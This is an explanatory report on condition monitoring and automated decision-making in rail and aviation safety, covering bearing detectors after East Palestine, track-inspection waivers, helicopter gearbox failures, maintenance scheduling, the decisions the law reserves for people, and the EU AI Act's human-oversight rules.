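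ProPublica also reported on a derailment at Sandusky, Ohio, in October 2022. According to Clyde Whitaker, a union official, the help desk learned that a wheel was heating up on a locomotive the train was towing, and dispatchers had the crew stop. A mechanic couldn't find the cause. Whitaker said that leaving the locomotive behind would have added about an hour to the journey, but a supervisor decided that the train should keep towing it. The train derailed four miles later and spilled thousands of gallons of molten wax. Norfolk Southern attributed the derailment to a hot wheel bearing.

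The account of the supervisor's decision comes from a union that was in dispute with the company over safety, and ProPublica could not establish the help desk's part in it. The known events still differ from those at East Palestine, because at Sandusky the monitoring worked and the train stopped in time. The mechanic's failure to find a fault then seems to have been taken as evidence that there wasn't one.

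Some freight railways gave their staff less freedom. CSX and BNSF told ProPublica that they had no such policy, and Canadian National said nobody could tell a crew to continue after a warning that required them to stop. A strict rule causes more needless delay, because staff sometimes know that a detector is faulty. But it also means they don't have to justify an hour's delay with only a suspicion.

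### Closer detectors and a shared algorithm

After the East Palestine derailment, Norfolk Southern put two people on duty at the desk, with the aim of having three, and lowered its temperature thresholds. Stephens (2024), in *FRA report on East Palestine derailment differs slightly from NTSB analysis*, reports that the railroad installed 187 more hot-bearing detectors, which reduced the average distance between detectors on busy routes to 12 miles.

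A rough calculation suggests that closer detector spacing could have helped. The bearing's surface temperature rose by 150°F over the 19 miles from Salem to East Palestine. If it rose steadily, a detector 12 miles after Salem, seven miles before the one at East Palestine, would have read about 198°F. That is above the NTSB's figure for a crew alarm and just below the FRA's. The bearing probably heated faster towards the end, so the actual reading might have been lower, but the crew would still have had a fair chance of a warning about ten minutes earlier.

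Norfolk Southern also quadrupled its number of acoustic detectors, which pick up the noise of a damaged bearing and can reveal a fault long before the bearing overheats. Unlike a change to the threshold on an existing sensor, a better sensor can catch more faults without stopping more healthy trains.

According to AAR, an industry-wide rule change in July 2025 requires railways to take a car out of service at a detector reading of 170°F instead of 200°F, provided they confirm that the bearing is hotter than others. AAR says this confirmation, like the second test in the illustrative example, is meant to avoid too many false positives. A car must also come out of service if a bearing is 95°F hotter than its mate.

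Neither limit would have caught the bearing at Salem. Its reading of 103°F was well below 170°F. If its mate was at a normal temperature, the difference between them was about 80°F, which is also below the limit.

The industry's other change is more relevant to a case like Salem. The six largest railways now run a common algorithm alongside their own to detect dangerous trends, and they share its alerts. Whether this would have stopped train 32N depends on how the algorithm treats a single jump after hours of normal readings, and on what a railway must do when it receives an alert.

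Railways are also installing trackside portals that photograph each car from all sides as it passes at full speed. Software searches the thousands of images for defects and sends possible ones to experts. The images could reveal cracks and loose parts that a temperature sensor can't detect, but experts then have another queue to work through.

AAR reports that the overall train accident rate fell by 14% in a year and that 2025 was the industry's best year on record. That figure covers accidents of every kind, including those caused by track problems and human error, so it can't show how many bearing failures the new detectors and rules prevented.

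### No binding federal rule in 2026

American railways installed their detectors voluntarily. The federal government doesn't require detectors or regulate where railways put them, how often railways inspect them or when a reading must stop a train, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's summary of a proposed law, *The Railway Safety Act of 2026* (2026). In 2024 the FRA asked Congress for the power to regulate detectors. In the meantime it could only give advice, Stephens reported that July in *FRA encourages railroads to make better use of hot bearing detector data* (2024).

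In May 2026 the House transportation committee voted 54–11 to add the Railway Safety Act to a larger transport bill, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel* (2026). The act would, among other things, require two-person crews on most large freight trains. President Trump supported it, and the rail industry opposed it.

The text published by the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2026) would require each large railway to submit a plan for its detectors. On main lines, detectors would have to be an average of 15 miles apart where the terrain allows, or 20 miles apart on lines that also have acoustic detectors. Trains would have to pass a detector at least ten miles before entering an urban area of 75,000 people or more. A railway could use a different arrangement if the government agreed it was at least as safe.

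An average spacing of 15 miles still permits long gaps between detectors, such as the 19-mile gap that follows an 11-mile one on the stretch from Sebring to East Palestine. The rule for urban areas would not have covered East Palestine either, because it has fewer than 5,000 inhabitants.

The bill is more cautious about the response to a reading than about spacing. It leaves temperature thresholds, and the action each one requires, to the Transportation Secretary, who would set them "to the extent necessary". The Secretary would also set standards for how reliably a railway finds defects before they become dangerous. A railway that failed to take the action in its own approved plan could be fined. That penalty would have made a difference at Salem only if the plan had required a real action after a sudden rise in temperature.

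Railways would have to train the analysts who review alerts, but the section on detectors doesn't set a minimum number of analysts. It also excludes individual alerts from the records that railways must keep for five years. Without records of individual alerts, an inspector would struggle to work out how many alerts analysts missed, or how many came from undamaged bearings.

Congress did not pass the bill in 2026, and even if it had, railways would have had up to five years to carry out their plans. In July, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy urged the Senate to attach the safety measure to either the full transport bill or a temporary extension of existing programmes. Ogozalek and Marquette (2026), in *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language to any highway*, reported that Shelley Moore Capito, a key committee chair, was leaning against adding it to an extension.

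By early November, the full House had not voted on the bill and was unlikely to do so before the new Congress in January, according to *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* (Davis, 2026). Rick Larsen, the Democrat expected to lead the House committee, wants to start the next negotiations from the same bill, so the detector rules could return. Davis, who writes for a transport campaign group, would prefer to start again.

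### Helicopter gearboxes

Helicopters are a harder test of condition monitoring than trains, because a train crew can stop when a bearing overheats, but a helicopter that loses its main rotor can't land safely. North Sea operators have used vibration monitoring since the 1990s. Sensors on the gearbox and other machinery record vibration in flight, and software compares it with the normal pattern for each part. Engineers usually review the results on the ground. The gearbox also has magnetic detectors that collect metal particles from its oil, because a damaged gear or bearing often sheds them.

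On 1 April 2009, the main gearbox of a Super Puma helicopter, G-REDL, broke up off the coast of Scotland, and all 16 people on board died. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch traced the failure to a fatigue crack in a planet gear, one of a set of gears that circle a central gear. Engineers had found a metal particle on one of the gearbox's magnetic detectors 36 flying hours earlier, but had not recognised it as a sign that the gear was breaking up. The monitoring gave no further warning. Magnets fitted elsewhere in the gearbox to trap debris had made particles less likely to reach the detector.

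On 29 April 2016, the main rotor of a related helicopter, an EC225, came off near the Norwegian island of Turøy, killing all 13 people on board. Norwegian investigators again found a fatigue crack in a planet gear. It had started at a tiny surface pit and grown mostly below the surface, shedding few particles. They concluded that the helicopter's monitoring systems and maintenance procedures were unlikely to have detected the crack.

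Planet gears are especially difficult to monitor because they move around inside the gearbox, so their vibration has to pass through other moving parts before it reaches a sensor on the casing. A lower threshold would not have helped much at Turøy because there was hardly any signal. The G-REDL engineers did have a signal, a single particle, but they misunderstood it. Similarly, under Norfolk Southern's rules, a single high reading was not enough to act on.

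These two accidents show that operators can't safely wait for a warning when a part may fail without one. They don't show that vibration monitoring is useless, because accident investigations don't cover the failures it catches in time. When EASA let the EC225 fly again later in 2016, it required operators to replace the planet gears sooner and check for particles more often. For these gears, regulators went back to relying on fixed intervals, which condition monitoring was supposed to improve on.

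### Predicting faults on airliners

Airlines mostly use condition monitoring to avoid delays. Suppose an air-conditioning valve that normally opens in two seconds has recently been taking three. If nobody notices, it may stick at a distant airport that has no spare. Software that tracks the valve over many flights can flag it several days before it sticks, so planners can schedule a replacement for a night when the aircraft is at a maintenance base. A mechanic signs for the work before the aircraft returns to service.

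Deciding whether to repair a vehicle is easier to delegate to software than deciding whether to stop a train. The planner usually has days to consider a warning, and many of the monitored parts have a backup, so a missed fault tends to cause a delay or a cancellation. A false warning wastes a part and some of a mechanic's time.

Delta Air Lines reported that it cancelled more than 5,600 flights for maintenance reasons in 2010 and only 55 in 2018. Predicting failures can't account for all of that drop, because Delta also replaced older aircraft over those years, and an airline can avoid cancellations by keeping more spare parts and spare aircraft. The count also excludes flights delayed by repairs.

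To isolate the software's effect, an airline would need to track individual warnings. Its workshops can test each part that mechanics removed after a warning, and the share found to be sound corresponds to the needless train stops. Its maintenance records also show which parts failed without a warning. If the airline lowers its warning thresholds, it should expect fewer of these failures and a larger share of sound parts among those removed. It can then compare the cost of the extra parts with the delays it avoided.

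## Automating track inspection and the planning of repair work

Railways have to judge whether their track, as well as their vehicles, is fit for use. In the United States, rules dating from 1971 govern how often people must inspect track, according to The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology*. On most main lines, people inspect it twice a week, on foot or riding slowly along the rails. Since 2018, freight railways have been trying to hand part of this work to measuring equipment.

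### What the equipment measures

A track geometry measurement system is a set of sensors on a rail car or locomotive that records the position of the rails as the train moves. It measures gauge (the distance between the rails), alignment (how far each rail deviates sideways) and surface (how far each rail dips or rises). It also measures the difference in height between the two rails and how abruptly that difference changes.

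The sensors can pick up a deviation of a fraction of an inch, which an inspector would easily miss. But an inspector can find a broken tie, a missing spike, a loose joint, a blocked drain or a damaged switch part, none of which the system measures. In a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2025), 12 senators counted 17 kinds of problem besides geometry that inspectors look for. Some of these eventually show up in the measurements (rotten ties, for example, let the rails spread apart), but a cracked switch part may not.

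### How a reading becomes a speed limit

American regulations divide track into classes, each with a speed limit and a set of tolerances. Standard gauge is 56.5 inches. On class 4 track, where freight trains may run at 60 mph, the gauge may widen to 57.5 inches. Classes 2 and 3 allow 57.75 inches and class 1 allows 58. Three readings on class 4 track would have these results:

| Gauge reading | Highest class the track still meets | Freight speed limit | Result |
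|---|---|---|---|
| 57.4 inches | 4 | 60 mph | No defect |
| 57.6 inches | 3 | 40 mph | Defect |
| 57.9 inches | 1 | 10 mph | Multiclass drop defect |

The Federal Railroad Administration (2025) counts a geometry reading as a defect if the track would comply only at the speed limit of a lower track class. If the track has to drop two or more classes, the reading is a "multiclass drop" defect. The railway can repair the track and keep the old speed, or impose the lower limit until it makes the repair.

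### Seven years of argument

In 2018 the FRA approved test programmes in which the largest freight railways combined automated measurement with fewer visual inspections. A federal appeals court rejected a challenge to BNSF's programme (D.C. Circuit, 2019). Several of the other railways never went below the legal minimum of visual inspections, so their tests couldn't show what happens when people inspect less often.

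In January 2021 the FRA gave BNSF a waiver, an exemption from the normal rule, to extend its programme to more routes. In 2022 it refused Norfolk Southern a similar waiver and refused to let BNSF expand further. It then ended the other test programmes. According to Trains' *Federal court orders FRA to allow BNSF Railway to expand track inspection*, the FRA argued in BNSF's case that exemptions for single railways would cut short an advisory committee's work towards a consensus.

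BNSF challenged the refusal in court. In March 2023 Judge Smith, in *BNSF Railway Company versus Federal Railroad Administration*, sent the decision back to the agency, which refused again in June. The House Transportation Committee (2023) quoted the court's finding that in BNSF's earlier programme "the defect rate decreased, the number of employees on the track decreased". In June 2024 Smith (2024) held that the second refusal was also arbitrary and reversed it. By then the FRA had no consensus to wait for, because in March 2024 it had closed the working group's task without a recommendation. The group had met 11 times since 2019.

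The railways' trade body, AAR, applied for an industry-wide waiver in April 2025. The FRA granted a narrower one on 5 December, open to any railway that meets its conditions.

| | What AAR requested | What the FRA allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections | Twice a month | Once a week |
| Automated measurement | Monthly | Monthly |
| Time to act on a defect | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| Time to act on a multiclass drop defect | 48 hours | None |
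| Return to normal inspections | After two months over a limit | The following week |

SMART-TD (2025), a train crews' union, had calculated that AAR's proposal would cut visual inspections by 75%. The FRA's version cuts them by half. The agency said it would consider a further reduction after the first year.

### Who has to act on a reading

The FRA's conditions require a trained railway employee to review all the data. Every reading outside the limits counts as a defect unless the reviewer finds it is an error, such as a false spike in gauge where two rails cross. Someone must then measure each defect at the track. The railway must repair the track, slow trains or close the line as soon as it is notified of a multiclass drop defect, and within 24 hours for any other defect.

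These instructions are much firmer than those for Norfolk Southern's bearing analyst before the East Palestine derailment, who could wait for another reading. But the 24 hours start only when the reviewer has validated the data. The FRA requires the review to be prompt and without unreasonable delay, but sets no time limit in hours. If a car records a defect on Friday evening and nobody reviews it until Monday, the railway could have until Tuesday to act. To object, the FRA would have to argue that the weekend was an unreasonable delay.

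### Returning to full inspection automatically

A railway may use reduced inspections only while its track has at most 2.0 defects and 0.1 multiclass drop defects per 100 miles tested. It must calculate both rates by the Saturday after a measurement run. If either is over the limit, visual inspections return to twice a week from Sunday until both rates are back within the limits.

This safeguard is useful because nobody has to decide that the experiment is going badly. A manager who had to decide would be under pressure to wait for another month's figures, which AAR's proposal would have allowed.

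How easily the rule takes effect depends on how a railway groups its lines, because the limits apply to each group's average. Union Pacific divided about 2,198 miles of track into ten groups of roughly 220 miles each. If its equipment tests such a group once in a month, a single multiclass drop defect gives a rate of 0.45 per 100 miles, well over the limit. CSX put all 4,516 miles of its track under the waiver into one group. Its equipment tested 26,730 miles in April 2026, an average of about six passes over the track. At that mileage, CSX would need 27 multiclass drop defects to exceed the limit, even if they were all on one bad stretch.

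The FRA anticipated that a railway could also stay under the limits by lowering the speed limit on a line just before a measurement run, so that looser tolerances applied, and restoring it afterwards without repairing anything. In the example above, a gauge of 57.6 inches would no longer count as a defect. The agency treats this as manipulating the data. It allows railways to lower the speed limit before a run only if they keep it lowered until they have repaired the track.

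A more basic weakness is that both limits are based on track geometry, while the waiver reduces the inspections that find other defects. If inspectors come half as often and more broken ties go unnoticed, the geometry defect rate may not change. Railways must report every derailment on the affected track within 24 hours, and the FRA can pause a waiver even if the railway has met every condition, but an official still has to notice the problem and act.

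Railways must also submit monthly reports listing inspections, defects, missed miles and derailments, which the FRA publishes with its own analysis. AAR had argued that automated measurement would find defects earlier, reduce injuries to inspectors and make railways more efficient. The FRA replied that it needed data to confirm this, but made collecting the data optional. CSX declined to collect it, according to *CSX-T Moves Forward with ATI Waiver Implementation* (2026) from the Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division (BMWED), the track workers' union and the waiver's main opponent.

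### What people and machines found

Union Pacific began reducing inspections on 29 March 2026, and BNSF did so on its southern lines on 5 April. BNSF was due to add its northern lines on 5 July, bringing its total to nearly 24,000 miles of track. CSX was due to start on 1 July, on lines that include much of the busy east coast corridor. BMWED estimated that the waiver would then cover nearly a third of the track of the largest American freight railways. Norfolk Southern joined on 2 August.

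The union argues that the railways' own reports undermine the case for the waiver. BMWED's *AAR Told Congress to Follow the Data. We Did* (2026) lists about 3,573 defects found by inspectors in the first month and 454 found by the equipment. Its separate figures for Union Pacific and BNSF's southern lines add up to only 3,170 and 247, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but inspectors found many more defects by either count.

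The comparison mixes different kinds of defect, though. Inspectors look for every fault in the track, and the equipment looks only for bad geometry. The union's summaries of the data that each railway submitted before starting allow a fairer comparison:

| Railway | All defects found by inspectors | Geometry defects found by inspectors | Defects found by equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNSF | 7,142 | 156 | 719 |
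| Union Pacific | 645 | 16 | 35 |
| CSX | 252 | 0 | 60 |

The equipment found more geometry defects than the inspectors did on all three railways. Nearly all the defects the inspectors found were of kinds the equipment can't detect. The figures therefore support both the railways' claim that the equipment measures geometry better and the union's claim that it can't replace an inspector.

Two details support the union's case. BNSF's inspectors found at least 42 multiclass drop geometry defects, while its equipment found only 10, perhaps because inspectors visited more often and knew where to look. At CSX, inspectors who went to check the defects the equipment had reported could not find a third of them. Some of these may have been false readings, and others may have appeared only under the weight of a train.

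The union also says that machines can detect only 26% of track defects. Elsewhere on the same page, it describes the other 74% as a share of the defects that inspectors identified, so these figures can't show how many defects inspectors missed.

Inspection frequency matters differently for the two kinds of fault. Suppose inspections come every T days and each has a probability q of catching a particular fault. A fault that appears at a random time then goes unnoticed for an average of

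T(1/q − ½) days

Suppose inspectors have a 50% chance of spotting a damaged switch part on each visit. They would find it after 5.25 days on average with two visits a week and 10.5 days with one. If they had only a 5% chance of spotting a slight alignment fault, they would take 68 days on average to find it with two visits a week. Equipment that runs every 30 days and catches 95% of such faults would find it in about 17 days on its own. These probabilities are invented, but they show how the waiver shortens the wait for geometry faults and lengthens it for other faults. Even a short average wait may be too long if a flood washes out the track overnight.

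Railroads also have to carry out the monthly measurements. According to the union, BNSF reported more than 1,000 untested miles in its first month and Union Pacific more than 100.

### Do fewer defects mean fewer derailments?

The railways' best evidence comes from the earlier trials. FreightWaves' *FRA slows Class I railroad implementation of improved track and train inspections* reports that a BNSF pilot reduced the rate of geometry defects between Los Angeles and Chicago by 63%. Norfolk Southern's test reduced the defect rate on a line through Virginia and Ohio nearly fivefold.

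The rate of defects found per mile tested can fall simply because a railway tests more often. Suppose four new defects appear each month on 100 miles of track, and the railway repairs each one as soon as testing finds it. One run a month finds four defects in 100 miles, a rate of 4 per 100 miles. Four runs a month find the same four defects in 400 miles, a rate of 1 per 100 miles. The track is deteriorating as fast as before. It is safer because each defect lasts days instead of weeks, but not necessarily four times safer.

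Bad track geometry can derail a train, so finding it sooner should prevent some derailments, but how many is unknown. When the FRA analysed the trials in 2023, it concluded only that they had demonstrated "potential safety benefits". Derailments are so rare that measuring the effect would take a long time. If a group of lines averages ten track-caused derailments a year, the number will typically vary by about three through chance alone, so a fall to eight would be weak evidence that earlier detection had helped.

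The same caution applies to unfavorable results. Union Pacific reported three derailments on its waiver lines in little more than a month, and three of its routes exceeded the limit for multiclass drop defects. Under the FRA's rule, a group over the limit has to go back to two visual inspections a week. But in groups as small as Union Pacific's, a single such defect may exceed the limit. The derailments are evidence against the waiver only if a second weekly inspection would probably have caught the faults that caused them.

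Four Norfolk Southern trains derailed near Altoona, Pennsylvania, in 2026, two of them after the company's waiver began. The company told the Altoona Mirror (*Norfolk Southern*, 2026) that it had not reduced visual inspections in the region and was using automated measurement to supplement them. The derailments therefore can't show that fewer inspections are dangerous. By the same reasoning, the FRA won't accept a good record from lines with full inspections as evidence that fewer inspections are safe.

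Opponents also cite an accident at Joplin, Montana, in September 2021, when an Amtrak train derailed on BNSF track in bad condition. Three passengers died and 49 other people were injured, according to TTD's *Transportation Labor Opposes Rail Industrys Dangerous Push to Weaken Track Inspections* (2025), a statement by an alliance of transport unions. The NTSB concluded that automated inspection "should not be used to supplant an inspector physically examining a track". This is a strong argument for keeping inspectors, but it doesn't show whether they need to inspect the track once or twice a week.

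BMWED also objects that, with automated measurement, managers set more of the repair priorities from computer-generated lists. An inspector at the track decides what needs attention now, taking account of recent weather, traffic and how several small faults combine. The FRA's deadlines limit managers' discretion over geometry defects, but managers still decide what to do about deteriorating track that has not yet crossed a limit.

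The union wants Congress to settle the question by law. *Amendment Offered by Ms. Titus of Nevada* (Titus, 2026), proposed in May, would require two visual inspections a week on faster main lines. It would also forbid any waiver for a method that fails to detect every recognised type of defect, a requirement no geometry system could meet. Without such a law, the existing waiver runs until December 2030.

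### Fitting repairs into four hours

Hong Kong's MTR has very little time to repair track faults because it can work on the running lines only after the last train at night. Lai and Chun's *Application of Artificial Intelligence for a Computerized Maintenance Scheduling System* gives the working period as 01:30 to 05:30. The Standard's *MTR gets rail smart in race against time* reports that two passenger trains on each line carry track sensors, so the company can measure the rails during the day.

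Since 2004, MTR has used software to decide which jobs get that time. *Engineering Works Scheduling for Hong Kong's Rail Network* (Chun and Suen, 2014) describes a version that went into full use in July 2013 and covered all the company's Hong Kong lines. It handled more than 2,600 jobs a week, over 200 of which needed a section of track to themselves. Planners from several departments had previously worked out the schedule together, keeping the rules in their heads.

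The software first checks each request when a planner or contractor enters it. It looks for jobs that would occupy the same section of track, and for cases where one job needs the power on to run an engineering train while another needs it off to keep its workers safe. It also checks wagons, drivers, permits and, on open-air sections, the total noise. The applicant learns of a conflict within seconds and can choose another night. Previously, a reply could take up to a week.

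The program then builds a weekly schedule, three weeks ahead. For each request, it decides whether to accept it and whether to combine the job with another. It considers high-priority jobs first, then earlier requests before later ones, and makes two passes through the list.

Suppose two locomotives are available and there are four requests, in order of priority. Job A replaces a rail and needs a locomotive and the power on. Job B delivers materials to the next section and also needs a locomotive. Job C needs a locomotive on another line. Job D repairs a cable beside job A and needs the power off. On the first pass the program grants A and B, but it has no locomotive for C and can't turn off the power for D. It then combines A and B so that they share a locomotive. On the second pass it gives the other locomotive to C, while D has to wait.

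This method is fast and resembles how MTR's planners worked, but it can't guarantee scheduling the largest possible number of jobs. A high-priority job that takes all night may displace three shorter ones, though the railway may want that if the long job is urgent.

Managers review the program's schedule at a weekly meeting and must approve it before it becomes official. Some conflicts still need negotiation between departments. If an urgent repair comes up later, the program looks for a slot that doesn't affect the approved jobs, and tries combining jobs only if it can't find one. On the night of the work, a traffic controller still grants each team access to the track. Lai and Chun report that the system cut this step from 75 seconds to 33. Controllers also confirm that the track is clear before they switch the power on for the first train.

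MTR tested the new program's rules on real requests before relying on them. It introduced the booking system without automatic scheduling in November 2012, collected several months of data, and ran the scheduler in parallel from May 2013. The tests showed that the rules had gaps and some settings needed adjusting. Chun and Suen write that the program eliminates human oversights because it checks every rule every time, but it can't check a rule that nobody has entered.

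Chun and Suen estimate productivity gains of more than US$1 million a year and say the system saves over 30 minutes of working time each night. Neither was neutral, since Chun's university built the scheduler and Suen was MTR's chief information officer. They also say the system contributed to the railway's 99.9% punctuality, but MTR's trains were already 99.7% punctual in 2004, the year the first version came into use, which left little room for improvement.

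The managers at the weekly meeting now have a different task from the planners who used to build the schedule. Because the program has already applied the rules, the managers gain little by rechecking them, so they can help more by looking for information the program lacks, such as that a contractor always finishes late or that two teams will need the same narrow tunnel entrance.

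## Decisions the law reserves for people

MTR's managers approve the weekly engineering schedule because the company requires it. For a few other operating decisions, the law requires a qualified person to decide, whatever the software recommends. These rules mostly apply just before an aircraft leaves or somebody starts work.

### Who must decide

Section 121.533 of the US federal aviation regulations, reproduced in the FAA's *Responsibility for operational control* (2014), makes the captain and the flight dispatcher jointly responsible for planning, delaying and releasing a domestic flight. The dispatcher must also monitor the flight, and must cancel or replan it if either the dispatcher or the captain thinks it can't operate safely as planned.

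A dispatch release authorises a flight. According to eCFR's *Responsibility for dispatch release*, the captain and dispatcher may sign it only if they both believe the flight can be made safely, so either can stop the flight. The dispatcher may let somebody else sign the release for a particular flight but may not delegate the authority to dispatch it. An airline could perhaps automate the signature, but the dispatcher would still have to decide whether to dispatch the flight.

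Similar rules cover the captain's command of the aircraft, a pilot's fitness to fly and the end of a repair.

| Decision | Who makes it | What they must establish | What they can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release a flight (US) | Dispatcher and captain | That the flight can be made safely, given the weather, route and fuel | To sign the release |
| Continue or divert (US) | Captain, as final authority over the aircraft | That continuing is safe | To continue as planned; in an emergency, to follow rules that would prevent a safe response |
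| Start or continue a duty (US passenger airlines) | Each pilot | That they are fit to fly, which they must state before each flight | Any duty they are too tired to fly safely |
| Return an aircraft to service (US) | Authorised mechanic or repairman | That the work followed the airline's manual and passed any required inspections, and that no known condition makes the aircraft unairworthy | To sign the release |
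| Return an aircraft to service (EU) | Certifying staff of an approved maintenance organisation | That the ordered work was done properly and no known fault endangers the flight | To issue the certificate |
| Direct trains (US) | Train dispatcher, certified under a 2024 rule | That train movements and track permissions follow the operating rules | To break a federal safety rule |

A pilot may have to refuse a duty even when it is within every limit on working hours. If a pilot reports being too tired, the airline must not let that pilot continue.

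None of the aviation rules in the table mentions the software that prepared the decision. A dispatcher is as responsible for a route chosen by a computer as for one worked out by hand. A mechanic who replaces a valve because a program flagged it certifies the replacement, not the program's prediction.

### Train dispatchers' certificates

American law regulates train dispatchers' qualifications but doesn't require a dispatcher and a driver to sign a joint release for each train. The FRA's *Certification of Dispatchers* (2024) took effect on 22 July 2024. It requires each railway to have an FRA-approved certification programme to ensure that its dispatchers have the necessary training, knowledge and skills, according to TTD's *FRA Should Reverse Efforts to Gut Certification Standards for Railroad Dispatch* (2026). The rule doesn't cover the quality of the software that advises dispatchers.

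On 15 May 2026, the FRA proposed to rescind the rule, and it later gave the public 30 more days to comment. The proposal responds to petitions asking the agency to reconsider the rule, according to congress.wiki's *Certification of Dispatchers* (2026). The dispatchers' union, ATDA, objected in *American Train Dispatchers Association Expresses concern with FRA's Move to Repeal Dispatcher* (2026), saying the rule was designed to set minimum national standards for training, testing and oversight. The rule stays in force unless the FRA issues a final decision to rescind it.

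Repeal would give each railway more freedom to decide what its dispatchers must know. This matters more where software proposes the order of trains, because dispatchers who cannot work out a good order themselves may struggle to notice when the software's proposal is poor.

### Settings that nobody signs

The law usually doesn't require an individual to sign for software settings such as the penalty in a crew solver, the weight given to a freight train's delay or the temperature that triggers an alert. Airlines must appoint qualified managers for operations and maintenance, and regulators approve some of their procedures. After IndiGo's operational collapse, the Indian regulator held particular executives responsible. But a planner can often change a setting that affects thousands of flights without anyone certifying that the new value is safe.

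Alert thresholds affect what the people who sign maintenance releases know about an aircraft. Suppose an airline's software requests an inspection whenever a valve takes more than three seconds to open, which happens on 50 aircraft a month. An engineer raises the threshold to four seconds, and the number falls to 20. The other 30 aircraft leave without that inspection, and any mechanic who releases them after other work can truthfully certify that there is no *known* problem.

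Similarly, a dispatcher can check that a crew can legally fly today's flight, but the release doesn't show how much spare time a solver cut from the crew's duty weeks earlier.

The crash of Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which did not involve a solver, shows how serious the consequences of such a setting can be. The plane crashed off California on 31 January 2000, killing all 88 people on board. The threads of a nut that held the jackscrew, a large screw that adjusts the horizontal tail, had worn away for lack of grease. In 1987 the airline lubricated the screw every 500 flying hours, but by 1996 it had extended the interval to eight months, or roughly 2,550 hours. The NTSB found that the longer interval made it more likely that one missed or inadequate lubrication would cause excessive wear. It listed the extension, and the FAA's approval of it, as contributing causes.

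In 1997 mechanics working on this aircraft found wear at the permitted limit and planned to replace the part, but a later shift measured the wear again, got a lower figure and returned the aircraft to service. The person signing off the work could have caught the problem, but the long intervals between checks left fewer chances to do so.

A dispatcher warned the captain of Flight 261 that landing in Los Angeles would cause a long delay. The captain had the authority to ignore the schedule and decided to divert there anyway, but the screw was already failing by then. The FAA later recorded the NTSB's recommendation that airlines not suggest continuing a flight for the sake of the schedule.

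### The EU's duty of human oversight

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, puts duties on both the companies that supply AI systems and the organisations that use them. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret, reject or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The supplier must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough independent checking. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

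The American dispatch rule requires two people to believe a flight is safe. Article 14 goes further by requiring that a system allow the people overseeing it to judge its output. But it sets no minimum time for a review, and its requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". More importantly for transport operators, it applies only to high-risk systems, which don't include most of the software that plans crews, trains and flights.

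A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is a safety component of a regulated product. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, gives examples of uses that are high-risk and uses that are not. It also explains that a supplier can't avoid the high-risk label simply by requiring a person to approve the output.

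| Software | Treatment in the draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusts traffic lights as road traffic changes | High-risk | It directly affects road safety |
| Analyses road traffic but doesn't directly change how it is managed | Not high-risk | It has no direct safety role |
| Predicts when road infrastructure needs maintenance | Not high-risk | It is one precaution among several |
| Ranks workers by punctuality and refused shifts, then assigns work | High-risk | It judges individual behaviour |
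| Assigns work by availability or required licence | Not high-risk | It uses objective job requirements |

The road-traffic category covers only software that serves as a safety component and is operated by a road authority or traffic-system operator that its government has designated as critical. "Road traffic" means surface roads, so the category excludes train dispatching and airport slot allocation.

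The draft is less clear about maintenance. The European Commission counts detecting worn safety-related parts as a possible safety function in regulated products, but it excludes predictive maintenance for roads because other safeguards remain. Whether a program that monitors a part is a safety component may therefore depend on whether anything else would catch the fault in time. A backup will probably take over if the program is wrong about an air-conditioning valve, but a train may have no other warning of an overheating bearing.

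### Would a crew roster count?

A solver that builds pairings before anyone knows who will fly them should fall outside the rule on allocating work because it doesn't assess individuals. So should a program that builds personal rosters from licences and availability. Language requirements are probably acceptable too if the flight needs them, but the Commission warns that an apparently neutral criterion must not stand in for nationality or ethnicity. A program that gave the best trips to crew members who rarely called in sick and usually accepted extra work would probably be high-risk, because it would assign trips based on their behaviour.

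Rostering by seniority is harder to classify. One program the draft treats as high-risk assigns civil servants to posts using their seniority, test scores and geographical preferences. That program decides where people will work for much of their careers, whereas a crew roster usually lasts a month, so an airline could argue that the cases are different. The draft does not settle the matter.

It is also unclear whether a conventional solver counts as "AI" under the Act. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition exclude some established optimisation methods. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lists "AI systems based on search and optimisation" among the technologies for the bodies that assess AI. An airline can't tell from either text alone whether a particular crew solver counts. A program that learns from past runs which trips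 to suggest is more likely to qualify than one that only follows written constraints.

### Aircraft, trains and the postponement

The Act has limited direct force over aviation and rail products. The draft describes AI that monitors a train's speed and prevents collisions as a safety component, but Article 14's oversight duty doesn't apply to it directly and would have to be imposed through railway law. In aviation, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed rules about AI safety components. The July amendment added this instruction to seven more articles of the EU's main aviation law.

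The amendment also narrowed what counts as a safety function. Software performs one if its supplier intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software intended only to improve performance, efficiency or automation does not perform one, but it can still be a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property. Suppliers mostly sell solvers to save money or reduce delays, so their classification usually depends on the effects of failure. If a train-ordering program that works through an interlocking failed, it would normally cause only delays. A roster program with a missing rest rule could put an exhausted crew in the cockpit, but a roster is not obviously a component of any regulated product.

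Even the systems the Act does cover have more time to comply. High-risk duties for listed uses, such as traffic control and work allocation, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for safety components of products start on 2 August 2028. EU legislators blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

Some systems will have even longer to comply. A supplier that first puts a high-risk shift-allocation program on the market in November 2027 can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. An operator that wants human oversight before the duties apply will have to ask for it in the purchase contract.

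### EASA's proposals and the FAA's roadmap

EASA is preparing rules to put the Act's requirements into practice in aviation. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA intends to amend several regulations, including those on aircrew, controllers' licences and air traffic management, so the framework could eventually affect daily operations as well as aircraft design.

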